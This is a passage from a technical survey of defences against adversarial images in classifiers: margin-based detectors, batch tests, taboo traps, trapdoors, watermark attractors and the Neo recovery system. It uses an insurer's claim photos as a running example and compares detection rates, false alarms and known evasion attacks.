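Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier with robustness that Tramèr describes as far beyond the state of the art, though none of the 12 papers had announced such a breakthrough. The strangest case was JTLA on MNIST, with an $L_2$ budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a 7 with a genuine 3, which no detector could be expected to notice.

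"Far beyond" fits some of the 12 better than others, because the gaps range from 2 to 74 percentage points. The comparison uses robust classifiers from about 2021 or earlier, so later progress may have closed some of the smaller gaps. Passing the check also proves little, since a plausible claim can still be wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to the verifier from a newer paper, *Learning to Verify*. With its usual thresholds on CIFAR-10, the verifier flagged 5.6% of clean images and missed 57.2% of successful PGD attacks, and its victim mislabelled 7.0% of clean images. Together, these rates imply a classifier with at least 30% accuracy against attacks that change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels. Tramèr puts the best classifier of the time at about 79% on the same measure, so the verifier's modest results are at least believable.

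### Claims about unaware attackers only

The theorem does not apply to an analyzer whose designers claim only that it works against unaware attackers. Robustness in Tramèr's sense covers every image within $\epsilon$, including those that only an attacker who knew about the analyzer would submit. A hidden analyzer may catch 99% of PGD images and still accept another nearby image that the classifier mislabels. The proof then fails at its second step, because the search could find that image and return its wrong label.

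High detection rates in the forensic setting therefore don't imply a breakthrough in classification, so readers have no reason to disbelieve them on those grounds. Most of the papers in Tramèr's survey had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case, which is reasonable when a paper presents its detector as robust in general, but would be unfair when a paper states plainly that the attacker is unaware of the analyzer, as Zhang, Chang and Lee do for their forensic setting.

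The theorem implies that an analyzer known to the attacker is subject to the same limits as a robust classifier at half the distance. If an analyzer's published detection rate is far above those limits, most of the difference probably depends on the attacker not knowing about it.

### Rejecting small margins

One kind of detection does not depend on keeping the analyzer secret. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues start from the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its class scores can change as the input changes. If the constant is $L$, altering the input by $\delta$ moves the list of scores by a distance of at most $L\|\delta\|_2$.

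Suppose a clean image $x$ has the label "stop", and the attacked image $\hat{x} = x + \delta$ has the label "speed limit". Let $q$ be the margin. The score for "stop" is at least $q(x)$ above the score for "speed limit" on the clean image, and at least $q(\hat{x})$ below it on the attacked image. The attack has therefore changed the difference between the two scores by at least $q(x) + q(\hat{x})$.

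When the whole list of scores moves a given distance, the gap between any two of them can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that distance. The extreme case is when one score rises, the other falls by the same amount and the rest stay still. With a perturbation budget of $\epsilon$, this gives

$$q(x) + q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon.$$

The analyst doesn't know $q(x)$, but it is positive, so

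$$q(\hat{x}) < \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon.$$

Every successful attack within the budget leaves a margin below this limit, so an analyzer that rejects all images with smaller margins catches every such attack, however the attacker made it. The owner can therefore publish the whole method, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit is 0.71. If the clean image had a margin of 0.50, the attacked version can have a margin of at most 0.21. No attack within the budget can change the label of a clean image whose margin is above 0.71. However, the test also rejects every clean image with a margin below 0.71.

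Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried this on SortNet, a network whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1. On CIFAR-10, the test caught all successful attacks, as it was guaranteed to. It also rejected 10.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0.

They present these false positive rates as a large improvement over a rule that rejects any image whose label SortNet can't guarantee within $\epsilon$. That rule rejected 59.0% of clean images at $\epsilon = 0.3$. But both rules compare the same margin with a multiple of $\epsilon$, so the improvement presumably comes from a different multiplier rather than a new way of detecting attacks.

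### When nobody knows the Lipschitz constant

The upper bounds that researchers can calculate on an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant are so large that the test would reject every input. A network like SortNet avoids this problem, but using one means replacing the victim and losing some accuracy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore estimate a local constant around each image.

Their basic detector takes the suspect image $z$ and attacks it for up to ten steps, without moving further than $\epsilon$, to get a copy $z'$. It measures both margins relative to the label of $z$, so $q(z')$ is negative if the copy has a different label. The estimate is

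$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\max(\|z - z'\|_2,\ \epsilon)},$$

and the detector flags the image if $q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\epsilon$. Since the copy never moves further than $\epsilon$, the maximum in the denominator is always $\epsilon$, and the right-hand side is just $q(z) - q(z')$. The rule then reduces to $q(z') \le 0$. In other words, the detector flags an image exactly when the owner's own attack can change its label, or bring it to a tie, within the budget.

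If an image is adversarial, the clean original lies within $\epsilon$ of it and has a different label. A perfect search of that region would therefore always find a change of label, without needing a Lipschitz constant. The owner's ten-step attack is a quick, imperfect version of that search, so the detector can miss an adversarial image only when the search fails. A refined version of the rule also moves the image towards a nearby point with a larger margin and uses the distance to that point. By the same algebra, it flags every image that the basic rule flags for a given copy, and some that come close to being flagged by the basic rule.

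Zhang, Zhu and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection. Detection is fully certified when a valid Lipschitz constant is known for the whole network, as with SortNet. With a local estimate, they call a detection certified if the estimate is at least as large as the proof requires for that image. Any other detection is only observed, meaning that it occurred in the experiment but no proof guarantees it.

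The refined detector caught 100% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 VGG16 network at a budget of 0.1, but only 75.0% were both caught and certified. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the figures were 99.7% and 63.8%.

The middle level is less useful to an owner than its name suggests. Checking whether the estimate was large enough requires the clean original, which researchers have in an experiment but an insurer doesn't. The insurer could quote the share of detections certified in past tests but could not tell whether a particular detection belonged to that share.

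The certified share also depends on the attacker. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested an aware attacker who looks for the wrong label with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, the refined detector still caught every attack, but the certified share fell from 75.0% to 8.5%. Using a larger estimate, taken from several attempts, raised it to 77.5%. In the earlier comparison with ordinary attacks, the larger estimate added 2 percentage points to the false positive rate.

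Observed detection was much better. On ImageNet, the refined detector caught at least 97.2% of the aware attacker's successful images. The overall attack success rate was at most 0.9% against the refined detector and at most 2.8% against the basic one. These are the best results against aware attackers in this section, but the test covers only one attack strategy, and without a full certificate nobody can rule out a more effective one.

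### The price of the guarantee

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, the aware attacker fooled the VGG16 network in 98.5% of attempts but never got past the refined detector. This is weak evidence that the detector can distinguish attacks from clean images, because it also rejected 93.6% of clean images at that setting.

The false positive rate depends heavily on the budget and on the victim. These are the refined detector's rates:

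| $L_2$ budget | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | VGG16 after adversarial training | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 20.0% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 32.2% | 32.8% | 15.4% |

The practical-looking 3.6% for ViT-B/16, a transformer network, applies only to a tiny attack budget. A standard 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.1, an attacker who saves the result as an ordinary 8-bit image can change at most 650 of them, each by a single brightness level. Changing every value by 8 levels, a common budget in other studies, gives an $L_2$ norm of about 12. Few attackers would limit themselves to 0.1, and the guarantee doesn't cover those who exceed it.

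Small budgets also leave few successful attacks to detect. On the ImageNet network in the aware-attacker test, an ordinary attack with a budget of 0.1 succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, and the aware attack in 14.1%.

The refined detector did worse in tests with an $L_\infty$ budget. On the CIFAR-10 VGG16 network, it rejected 80% of clean images at a budget of 1.5 brightness levels and 90.5% at 2 levels.

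The cause is the victim's own margins: if an ordinary attack can change the label of most clean images within the budget, then most clean images look like possible attacks, and a test of this kind has to reject them. Changing the detector can't fix this, but adversarial training can help because it moves clean images further from the boundaries. At a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained network's rate was 32.2%, which would still mean rejecting almost a third of honest customers. Training on noisy images helped less, leaving the rate at 51.5%. Both remedies require retraining the victim, which an owner with a fixed model cannot do.

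The detectors may also be too slow. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues want detectors that keep up with a car's cameras, which they say allow tens of milliseconds. On the graphics card they used, the basic detector took 190 milliseconds to check an ImageNet picture, and the refined one took 421. The refined detector was about nine times as fast as randomized smoothing, which took 3.8 seconds, but both detectors are still too slow for a car.

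### The margin test against A²D

A²D is closely related to these margin detectors, but it counts the steps needed to change the label instead of checking whether the label changes within a fixed distance. Its owner can therefore choose the false positive rate directly, while the owner of a margin detector chooses a budget and has to accept the resulting false positive rate.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared the two on ViT-B/16, using attacks prepared without knowledge of either detector:

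| $L_2$ budget | Margin test: attacks caught | Margin test: clean images flagged | A²D: attacks caught | A²D: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 89.5% | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 93.1% | 11.2% |

The refined margin detector catches more attacks than A²D at every budget. It also raises fewer false alarms at budgets up to 0.3, but A²D raises fewer from 0.5 onwards. At a budget of 0.1, an alarm from the margin detector has a likelihood ratio of about 28, compared with 8 for A²D. At 1.0, the ratios are 3.7 and 8.3. At the larger budgets, an investigator who needs an alarm to be strong evidence of an attack would therefore prefer A²D, while an owner who must not miss an attack would still choose the margin detector.

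ContraNet, a detector that offers no guarantee, generates an image to match the victim's label and measures how far it differs from the suspect image. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.5, it caught 85.0% of attacks and flagged 9.0% of clean images, while the refined margin detector caught 100% and flagged 93.6%. ContraNet is clearly more useful there if the attacker doesn't know of it. Neither comparison included an attacker who knew of A²D or ContraNet, so these figures don't show which of the three detectors an owner should trust against such an attacker.

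### Guaranteeing the false alarm rate instead

Other designers guarantee the false positive rate and measure the detection rate by experiment. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of recent images as a whole differs from a reference set of clean ones. It uses features from one of the victim's last layers, and measures how widely they are spread and how they respond to random noise.

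To decide how large a difference is suspicious, the analyzer repeatedly mixes the batch with the reference images, splits the mixture at random into two new groups, and measures the difference between them. It flags the batch if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones. When the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference images, it is equivalent to another random group, so the chance of a false alarm is at most about 5%. This limit holds whatever attackers know, because they have no influence over a clean batch.

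Judging images in batches can make faint traces detectable. An earlier such test flagged 91% of batches of 100 adversarial images, but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues report almost perfect detection with batches of ten when each pixel value could change by up to 4 brightness levels, and say that their method also withstood an attack designed against it. Tramèr's reduction covers only detectors that judge one image at a time, so it doesn't rule out this result. But no theorem guarantees the detection rate, and the method's designers again created the attack themselves.

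The guarantee also requires batches to resemble the reference set, a condition that an insurer could easily break. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless differences can trigger an alarm. Ten photographs from one honest customer all show the same car in the same light, so they are not a random sample of the insurer's photographs, and the 5% limit would not apply to them. The insurer could mix photographs from many customers in each batch, but after an alarm it would have to find out whose photograph was responsible.

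## How does a hidden analyzer differ from a defence built into the model?

Anyone setting up a defence has to make two choices that are easy to confuse. One is whether the attacker can see what the analyzer decides. The other is whether the owner changes the victim classifier. Hidden analyzers usually go with unmodified classifiers, and defences built into the model usually show their results to every user, but the other two combinations are also possible:

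| | Attacker can't see the result | Attacker can see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Victim unmodified | An insurer secretly runs feature squeezing on photographs filed with claims | A website puts MagNet in front of its classifier and shows users the rejections and labels at once |
| Victim modified | An owner plants trapdoors in the classifier and keeps the detector's alarms private | A classifier with planted attractors returns the recovered label |

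Trapdoors and attractors, explained later in this section, are proactive defences, so the owner has to install them before the attack. A trap added in March doesn't help an investigator examine a photograph that a customer prepared against February's classifier, but the investigator can run a passive analyzer on that photograph years later.

### One model that returns a label

In the integrated setting, the owner combines the classifier, the detection analyzer and the recovery analyzer into one model. The model classifies the input and checks it for signs of attack. If it detects an attack, it replaces the label with the recovered one. Users see only the final label.

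On the insurance website, a customer might alter a photograph until the classifier inside the model labels the damage "severe". If the detector flags the alteration and the correct label is recovered, the website still displays "minor", and the customer learns that the alteration failed.

One argument for this design is that an attacker has to fool the classifier and also either evade the detector or make the recovery analyzer return a wrong label. The argument against it is that the attacker learns from each query whether the image has beaten the whole defence.

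Both arguments are right, but they make different comparisons. The integrated model is harder to fool than the classifier alone. A hidden analyzer imposes the same constraints, since a photograph that fools the classifier still fails if it triggers the analyzer. But when the attacker can't see the analyzer's result, they don't know which images fail, so they can't search for one that passes. Feedback can't hurt an attacker who uses it sensibly, because they could always ignore it.

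A model with a built-in defence is a classifier that labels every input, so the known difficulty of building robust classifiers applies to it directly, without the slow conversion in Tramèr's proof.

### Taboo traps

Passive detectors such as NIC learn how a classifier's activations normally behave. In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2018) instead retrain the classifier to keep its activations on normal inputs within chosen limits, and treat any activation outside those limits as a sign of attack.

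The owner first records the largest activation in each layer for every training image, and uses these values to set a threshold for the layer. Retraining then adds a penalty for activations that exceed their thresholds:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \times (\text{number of activations over the threshold})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the threshold in one layer is 3.0. After retraining, clean images should rarely produce an activation above 3.0 there. If a new image produces 3.4, the detector flags it. An attacker who doesn't know about the threshold has no reason to keep activations below it.

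This check takes very little computation. On a small MNIST network, it added no multiplications, while MagNet's detector added 20% to the computation. Shumailov and colleagues designed the check for low-cost devices that don't have the resources to run a second network.

The trap works best against crude attacks. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a false positive rate below 1%, it caught 91% of successful FGSM images at a budget of 0.08, or about 20 brightness levels, but only 1% at a budget of 0.02, or about 5 levels. It caught 94% of PGD images, but the smallest PGD budget was 0.07, or about 18 levels, more than twice the 8 levels common in other studies. It caught at most 5% of DeepFool images. Shumailov and colleagues say they aim to stop attacks that take little computation, at scale, and do not count DeepFool among these.

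The choice of activation limits has been compared to a cryptographic key. Two products could use the same method but restrict different activations, so an attacker who studied one would not know the limits in the other. On MNIST, detectors using three different keys caught 94%, 92% and 61% of images from the same PGD attack. Some keys are much weaker than others, so an owner would have to test each new one. This experiment doesn't show whether an attacker who has learned one key can evade a detector that uses another.

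### Trapdoors

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, plant a weakness called a trapdoor in the classifier. The trapdoor is a faint pattern that makes the classifier give almost any image a particular label. An attacker looking for a small change that produces that label should find the trapdoor before finding a natural weakness.

To plant one, the owner adds the pattern to some of the training images and gives them the trapdoor's label. Each affected pixel becomes

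$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern's value and $m$ its strength, set to 0.1 in the experiments. A pixel with a value of 100 and a pattern value of 255 becomes 115.5. Training then teaches the classifier to label clean images correctly and to give images with the pattern the trapdoor's label. Attackers use the same technique to plant "backdoors" in other people's models.

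The owner next records the average activations just before the final scores for images that contain the pattern, and this average is the trapdoor's signature. For each new image, the detector calculates the cosine similarity between the image's activations and the signature. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning an exact match in direction. The detector flags the image if the similarity exceeds a threshold set from clean images.

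Every label needs its own trapdoor, so Shan, Wenger and colleagues planted 1,283 in a face-recognition network, one per person. Across four datasets, the trapdoors lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.04 percentage points. The detector caught at least 94.0% of images from each of six attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 88.3% at a rate of 2%.

Trapdoors make it easier to catch confident attacks, which some passive detectors often miss. When the researchers raised the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence setting from 0 to 50, LID's detection rate fell below 2% on all four datasets. The trapdoor detector's rate stayed between 97% and 100% for settings from 0 to 100. The researchers suggest that raising the confidence makes an attack less likely to stop at a small natural weakness and more likely to follow the strong shortcut that the owner planted.

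These results assume an attacker who has the classifier's weights but not the detector or the training data, and who treats the classifier as undefended. After a conference accepted the paper, Carlini offered to test the defence. He designed two attacks that map the region the detector flags and then search for alterations outside it, using up to 10,000 optimization steps. Shan, Wenger and colleagues report that these attacks "effectively break the base version of trapdoors". They suggest planting several trapdoors per label and choosing the signature's neurons at random, but call their results for these remedies preliminary.

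### Attractors

Trapdoors also have a theoretical gap. Shan, Wenger and colleagues prove that an alteration resembling the trapdoor will fool the classifier, but not that an attacker's search will find one. The second version of *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020) describes a network where it might not. One part of the network checks whether the trapdoor pattern is present, and the result determines how much weight the trapdoor gets in the final scores. On a clean image, that weight is close to zero, so the gradient comes almost entirely from the ordinary classifier and does little to lead an attacker to the trapdoor, even though the trapdoor works.

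Zhang, Chang and Lee therefore put the condition on the gradient itself. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the function that the attacker tries to increase or decrease, such as the loss for class $t$. A point $x_0$ is a $\mu$-attractor if it has a surrounding region, called its basin, in which every image $x$ satisfies

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y_t),\; x_0 - x\big) \ge 1 - \mu,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_t$ for class $t$. In other words, the gradient anywhere in the basin points roughly towards $x_0$. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the attractor lies 3 units away in the first and 4 in the second. If the gradient there is (4, 3), the cosine is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the condition holds at that point for any $\mu$ of at least 0.04.

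To scatter attractors everywhere, they use a digital watermark decoder. A watermark hides a message in an image through small pixel changes, and the decoder $W$ measures how strongly an image matches each possible message. The owner assigns one message to each class and adds the decoder's output to that of the original classifier $C$:

$$M(x) = \frac{C(x) + W(x)}{|C(x) + W(x)|}$$

Users and attackers see only $M$. The decoder has to change the gradients a lot without changing the labels much. This is possible because a function can be small and still have steep slopes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to $x$ changes its value by at most 0.01, but the added term has a slope of up to 10, compared with 1 for $x$ alone. On MNIST, the decoder's outputs were much smaller than the classifier's, but its gradients were much larger. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.1% to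 90.0%.

The main decoder divides the brightness scale into steps, with values that alternately stand for 0 and 1. With a step of 3, the values for 0 are 1.5, 7.5, 13.5 and so on, and those for 1 are 4.5, 10.5, 16.5 and so on. Except at the ends of the scale, every pixel is within 3 levels of a value for either bit, so every image is close to a watermarked version for every class. The decoder also uses a step of 128, because some attacks average gradients over many iterations or images, which would smooth out the finer pattern.

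Because each class has its own message, an attacker who lowers the score for a class also tends to lower the match with its message, and an attacker who raises the score tends to raise the match. The detection analyzer examines the list of matches, $\hat{w} = W(x)$, and flags the image if any of three conditions holds:

- The highest match is above an upper limit, $\max(\hat{w}) > U$, which suggests a targeted attack.
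- The lowest match is below a lower limit, $\min(\hat{w}) < L$, which suggests an untargeted attack.
- The matches vary too much, $\mathrm{stdev}(\hat{w}) > \sigma_0$, which suggests that someone has been optimizing the combined scores.

Suppose the matches for "minor", "moderate" and "severe" damage are all near 0.50 for a clean photograph. An untargeted attack on "minor" might change them to 0.10, 0.55 and 0.52. If $L$ is 0.30, the detector flags the image.

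The paper's two versions recover the label differently. In the first, the analyzer returns the class with the lowest match, on the reasoning that the attacker must have pushed it down. This correctly gives "minor" in the example above. But a targeted attack towards "severe" might produce matches of 0.49 for "minor", 0.48 for "moderate" and 0.90 for "severe". The analyzer would then return "moderate" because of a difference that means very little. The second version therefore keeps this rule only for untargeted attacks. For targeted ones, it returns the label that the original classifier $C$ gives without the watermark decoder, since the attack has mostly changed the decoder's output.

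On CIFAR-10, the second version recovered the labels of 100% of detected PGD images and 99.1% of detected DeepFool images. For targeted attacks, recovery ranged from 97.8% for Carlini-Wagner to 10.9% for JSMA. Universal perturbations are untargeted, but their recovery rate was also only 10.9%. Detection was over 92% for both JSMA and universal perturbations.

### The gain over passive analyzers

In the forensic setting, attractors did best where passive detectors had struggled. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's overall attack success rate was 1.9% against attractors, compared with 90.8% against LID, 98.5% against feature squeezing and 78.5% against MagNet. When Zhang, Chang and Lee lowered the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%, attractors kept most of their detection rate and still caught 98.0% of DeepFool images. At that setting, an alarm would multiply the odds of a DeepFool attack by 196, compared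 with 1.6 for LID at its own threshold.

The size of this advantage is doubtful, because the figures for the passive detectors come from DEEPSEC. Shan, Wenger and colleagues ran the same three detectors using the designers' code and measured much higher detection rates on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10: 90% for LID (19.9% in DEEPSEC), 100% for feature squeezing (0.9%) and 88% for MagNet (38.4%). Different attack settings may explain part of the gap, but the gap adds to the earlier doubts about DEEPSEC's version of feature squeezing.

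In the comparison by Shan, Wenger and colleagues, trapdoors caught an average of 97% of attacks on CIFAR-10, MagNet 93%, LID 90% and feature squeezing 78%. MagNet's false positive rate was 7.4% rather than 5%, which slightly inflates its detection rate. By these figures, planting traces improves detection, but by much less than DEEPSEC's results suggest.

### The same defence, hidden and visible

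Zhang, Chang and Lee also tested attractors with the recovered labels visible to the attacker, which makes their paper a rare direct comparison of the forensic and integrated settings. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Forensic setting | Integrated setting, first version | Integrated setting, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Universal perturbations | 4.9% | 39.3% | 28.1% |
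| DeepFool | 1.9% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

Seeing the final label helped the attacker in most cases. DeepFool's success rate fell slightly in the first version, but in the second, success rates rose for all 18 attacks. Carlini-Wagner's, for example, rose from 0.3% to 10.4%. Without any defence, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner each fooled the classifier in 100% of attempts.

The large rise for universal perturbations is partly due to a difference in what the figures count. The forensic figures count only attacks that escape detection, while the integrated ones appear to count every wrong final label, including cases where the attack was detected but recovery returned the wrong class. Adding failed recoveries to the forensic figures, based on the second version's detection and recovery rates, gives rough estimates of 0.0% for PGD, 2.8% for DeepFool and about 78% for universal perturbations. On that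 basis, universal perturbations did less harm when the attacker could see the final label. PGD gives the clearest evidence that seeing the final label helps the attacker, because recovery never failed on the PGD images that the hidden analyzer detected.

The difference matters when an owner decides how to respond to a flag. An insurer that sends flagged photographs to a human reviewer should look at the 4.9%, but one that relabels them automatically should worry about the 78%.

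An experiment with Sign-OPT, an attack that uses only the victim's labels, illustrates both arguments about the integrated setting. Sign-OPT makes up to 40,000 queries per image and, by design, always ends with an image that the victim mislabels. On CIFAR-10, the hidden attractor analyzer caught 94.7% of these images. When the attacker could see the detection and recovery results, the attack always succeeded because it could continue until an image passed. However, the average alteration had to be about 2.5 times as large as on an undefended classifier (0.251 against 0.102).

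Neither setting tested an attacker who exploited the construction, because the attacker could use the combined model's gradients but did not know that the model consisted of two parts. Anyone who could read the model's structure would separate the classifier from the watermark decoder and attack the classifier directly. Zhang, Chang and Lee acknowledge that it would make no sense to give real attackers this access.

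### Ways around planted traces

Zhang, Chang and Lee made the parts harder to separate by training a classifier and a watermark decoder that share all their layers except the last, then adding the two final layers together. The result looks like an ordinary network. They know of no attack that can separate the two parts, though they suspect one could exist.

Disguising the model makes the defence less effective. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's overall success rate rose from 1.9% to 38.5%, although an extra threshold on the difference between class scores reportedly could reduce it to zero. On MNIST, PGD's success rate rose from 0.0% to 24.4%. The disguised model also uses a simpler watermark, without the two step sizes, which may account for some of the loss.

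An attacker who knows how attractors work, but not which messages the owner chose, may not need to separate anything and can instead smooth the gradients. Zhang, Chang and Lee modified PGD to average gradients over earlier steps and over random points near the image, which partly evens out the small potholes left by the watermark. With the false positive rate at 0.5%, this attack had an overall success rate on CIFAR-10 of 24.3% against the original combined model and 46.2% against the disguised one. Ordinary PGD had a success rate of only 0.1% against the original. The modified attack required general knowledge of the method but no access to the analyzer.

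Attackers can also avoid the traps by preparing images on a substitute model trained on similar data. The substitute has no attractors, so images made with it carry no watermark trace. They may still fool the victim, because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

Zhang, Chang and Lee gave the attacker a substitute with the same architecture as the victim and a large labelled dataset with the same classes. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

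| Attack on the substitute | Undefended victim | Disguised attractor model | Attractor model plus second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.1% | 73.3% | 12.6% |
| PGD | 62.9% | 59.0% | 13.2% |
| DeepFool | 25.1% | 25.3% | 10.3% |

Attractors gave almost no protection here. Most of the improvement in the last column came from a second, adversarially trained classifier inside the analyzer, which flags any image the two classifiers label differently. An owner could also place such a classifier beside an unmodified victim, so this part of the defence doesn't depend on planted traces.

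Shan, Wenger and colleagues were much more optimistic about trapdoors. They prepared adversarial images on a clean version of each classifier, found that at most 3% of them fooled the version with trapdoors, and concluded that adding trapdoors had stopped the images from transferring. But they counted an image as successful only if the victim gave it the attacker's chosen label, and targeted attacks often transfer badly even without a defence. In Zhang, Chang and Lee's experiments, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack transferred to an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in only 3.0% of attempts. The trapdoors may therefore have contributed little to the low rate. A fair test would compare that rate with the rate between two clean classifiers, and would include untargeted attacks.

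How the attacker builds the substitute also matters. Shan, Wenger and colleagues trained one on the outputs they got by querying a trapdoored traffic-sign classifier. The substitute inherited the trapdoors, and the detector caught more than 95% of the adversarial images made with it. A careful attacker would therefore train on independent data instead. Such data is easy to find for common objects or digits, but it may not be for an insurer's own damage categories.

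### Which secret has to hold

Each approach depends on hiding something, though not the same thing:

| Approach | What must stay secret | What the owner can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden passive analyzer | That someone checks the input, and the result of the check | Switch to another method, though attackers will still expect a check |
| Taboo trap | Which activations the owner restricted, and the limits | Retrain with a different key |
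| Trapdoors | The detector and the training data | Retrain with new trapdoors and record new signatures |
| Attractors | The original classifier, the watermark messages and the training data | Choose new messages, or retrain if the classifier itself has leaked |

Keeping a key secret inside the model fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than hiding the existence of an analyzer, because the owner can replace the key. But attackers may be able to extract the key from the model or, as the smoothing attack shows, succeed without it. This is much easier for an attacker who has the weights and can study them indefinitely than for a customer who can only query a website.

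The training data needs protection because an attacker who has it can train a classifier without the traces. This condition is hard to meet for anyone using a public dataset or a pre-trained model that others can download in its original form.

Replacing a key can also mean retraining the classifier, as it does for taboo traps and trapdoors, and the retrained classifier may need a new safety approval. The simple form of attractors leaves the original weights unchanged and only adds the decoder's output, which helps an owner who can't retrain. It is still not passive, because it changes the scores that users receive and occasionally the label.

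The best attractor results, from the forensic experiments, depend on the attacker knowing neither that an analyzer will examine the image nor that the classifier contains traces. Revealing the final labels raised PGD's success rate to about 7%, and an attacker who knew about the traces but couldn't see the analyzer succeeded about 24% of the time. These tests used different false positive rates, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that hiding the analyzer may not be enough to protect a classifier with planted attractors.

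### Replacing a leaked model

An attacker may also steal the whole classifier. Images that fool the stolen model will often fool the owner's replacement too. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system called Neo that trains replacement versions and detects images prepared against the stolen ones.

Neo makes the versions differ by adding unrelated artificial images to their training data. A generator network produces a different kind of image for each label and each version. One version might learn that certain artificial images also count as "cat", while the next learns a different set. Accuracy on real images stays within a percentage point of a normal classifier's, but the versions behave differently on inputs unlike real images.

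An adversarial image usually fits the stolen version better than the replacement, because the attacker optimized it on the stolen one. Neo measures this difference using the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a version gives to a label. If $F_{\text{new}}$ is the replacement, $F_1$ to $F_i$ are the stolen versions and $y$ is the label that the replacement gives to image $x$, the filter calculates

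$$\Delta_{\max}(x) = \max_{j = 1, \dots, i}\; \ell(F_{\text{new}}(x), y) - \ell(F_j(x), y).$$

Suppose the stolen version gives an adversarial image's wrong label a probability of 0.999, and the replacement gives it 0.25, which is enough to beat the nine other classes. The losses are 0.001 and 1.386, so the difference is 1.385. A clean image with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95 has a difference of 0.03. On CIFAR-10, the differences for clean images centred on zero and stayed below 0.5, while those for PGD images prepared on one stolen version averaged 1.62. The owner sets the threshold using clean images alone.

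Without the filter, attacks prepared on stolen versions fooled the next version in 86.6% of attempts on average. These attacks were targeted, which is another reason not to treat the 3% transfer rate for trapdoors as a general result. After one theft, the filter caught at least 99.3% of adversarial images from each of three attacks on all four datasets at a 5% false positive rate, and at least 98.9% at a 1% false positive rate.

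An attacker who steals several versions can look for images that fool all of them, and these images fit any single version less closely. By the seventh theft, the filter's detection rate on CIFAR-10 had fallen to 81%. Shan, Ding and colleagues count a theft as recoverable if attacks on the next version succeed no more than 20% of the time. With Neo, the owner could recover from an average of 7.1 to 10.9 thefts, depending on the dataset and attack. They also adapted trapdoors to the same task by planting different ones in each version, but the owner could then recover from at most 1.6 thefts. An attacker with several versions can use weaknesses that the versions share to avoid the trapdoors specific to each.

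Neo is designed for an attacker who knows how the system works and has every stolen version and filter, along with a tenth of the training data. The owner keeps the current version's weights secret, as well as the remaining training data and the artificial pictures, which the owner moves to an offline server. Under these assumptions, Shan, Ding and colleagues tried seven attacks designed to evade Neo, and none reduced the number of recoverable thefts by more than 1.7. The most worrying attack moved images away from the point where they fitted the stolen version best. Fewer than 36% of these images fooled the replacement, and 37% of those that did got past the filter. The designers expect that someone could devise stronger attacks.

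Each theft also makes the next one more damaging, because the filter needs copies of all the stolen versions. Someone who first breaks into the server after six earlier thefts gets seven versions at once. The computation grows too. After seven thefts, checking and classifying an ImageNet picture took 91 milliseconds, compared with 13 for a single version, though running the versions in parallel could reduce the delay. Neo also can't help until the owner notices the theft. Before that, attackers can use the current version's own weights against it.

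## What else can an investigator learn from an adversarial input?

Suppose the insurer's analyzer flags a photograph of a scratched car door, and a human reviewer agrees that someone altered it. The investigator may then want to know which attack produced the alteration and which model the attacker used to prepare it. The answers could suggest whether two suspicious claims involve the same tools, and whether the attacker worked on the insurer's own classifier or on a substitute.

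*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) was an early attempt to infer the attack algorithm, the model and the attack's settings from a single altered input. The hope was that this would eventually help link attacks to particular groups.

### Which attack produced the alteration?

In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify which attack produced an adversarial image. They ran 13 attacks against three ImageNet classifiers to produce more than 180,000 images. The attacks belong to three families: gradient-based attacks such as FGSM, PGD and DeepFool; decision-based attacks, which use only the classifier's predicted labels; and universal perturbations.

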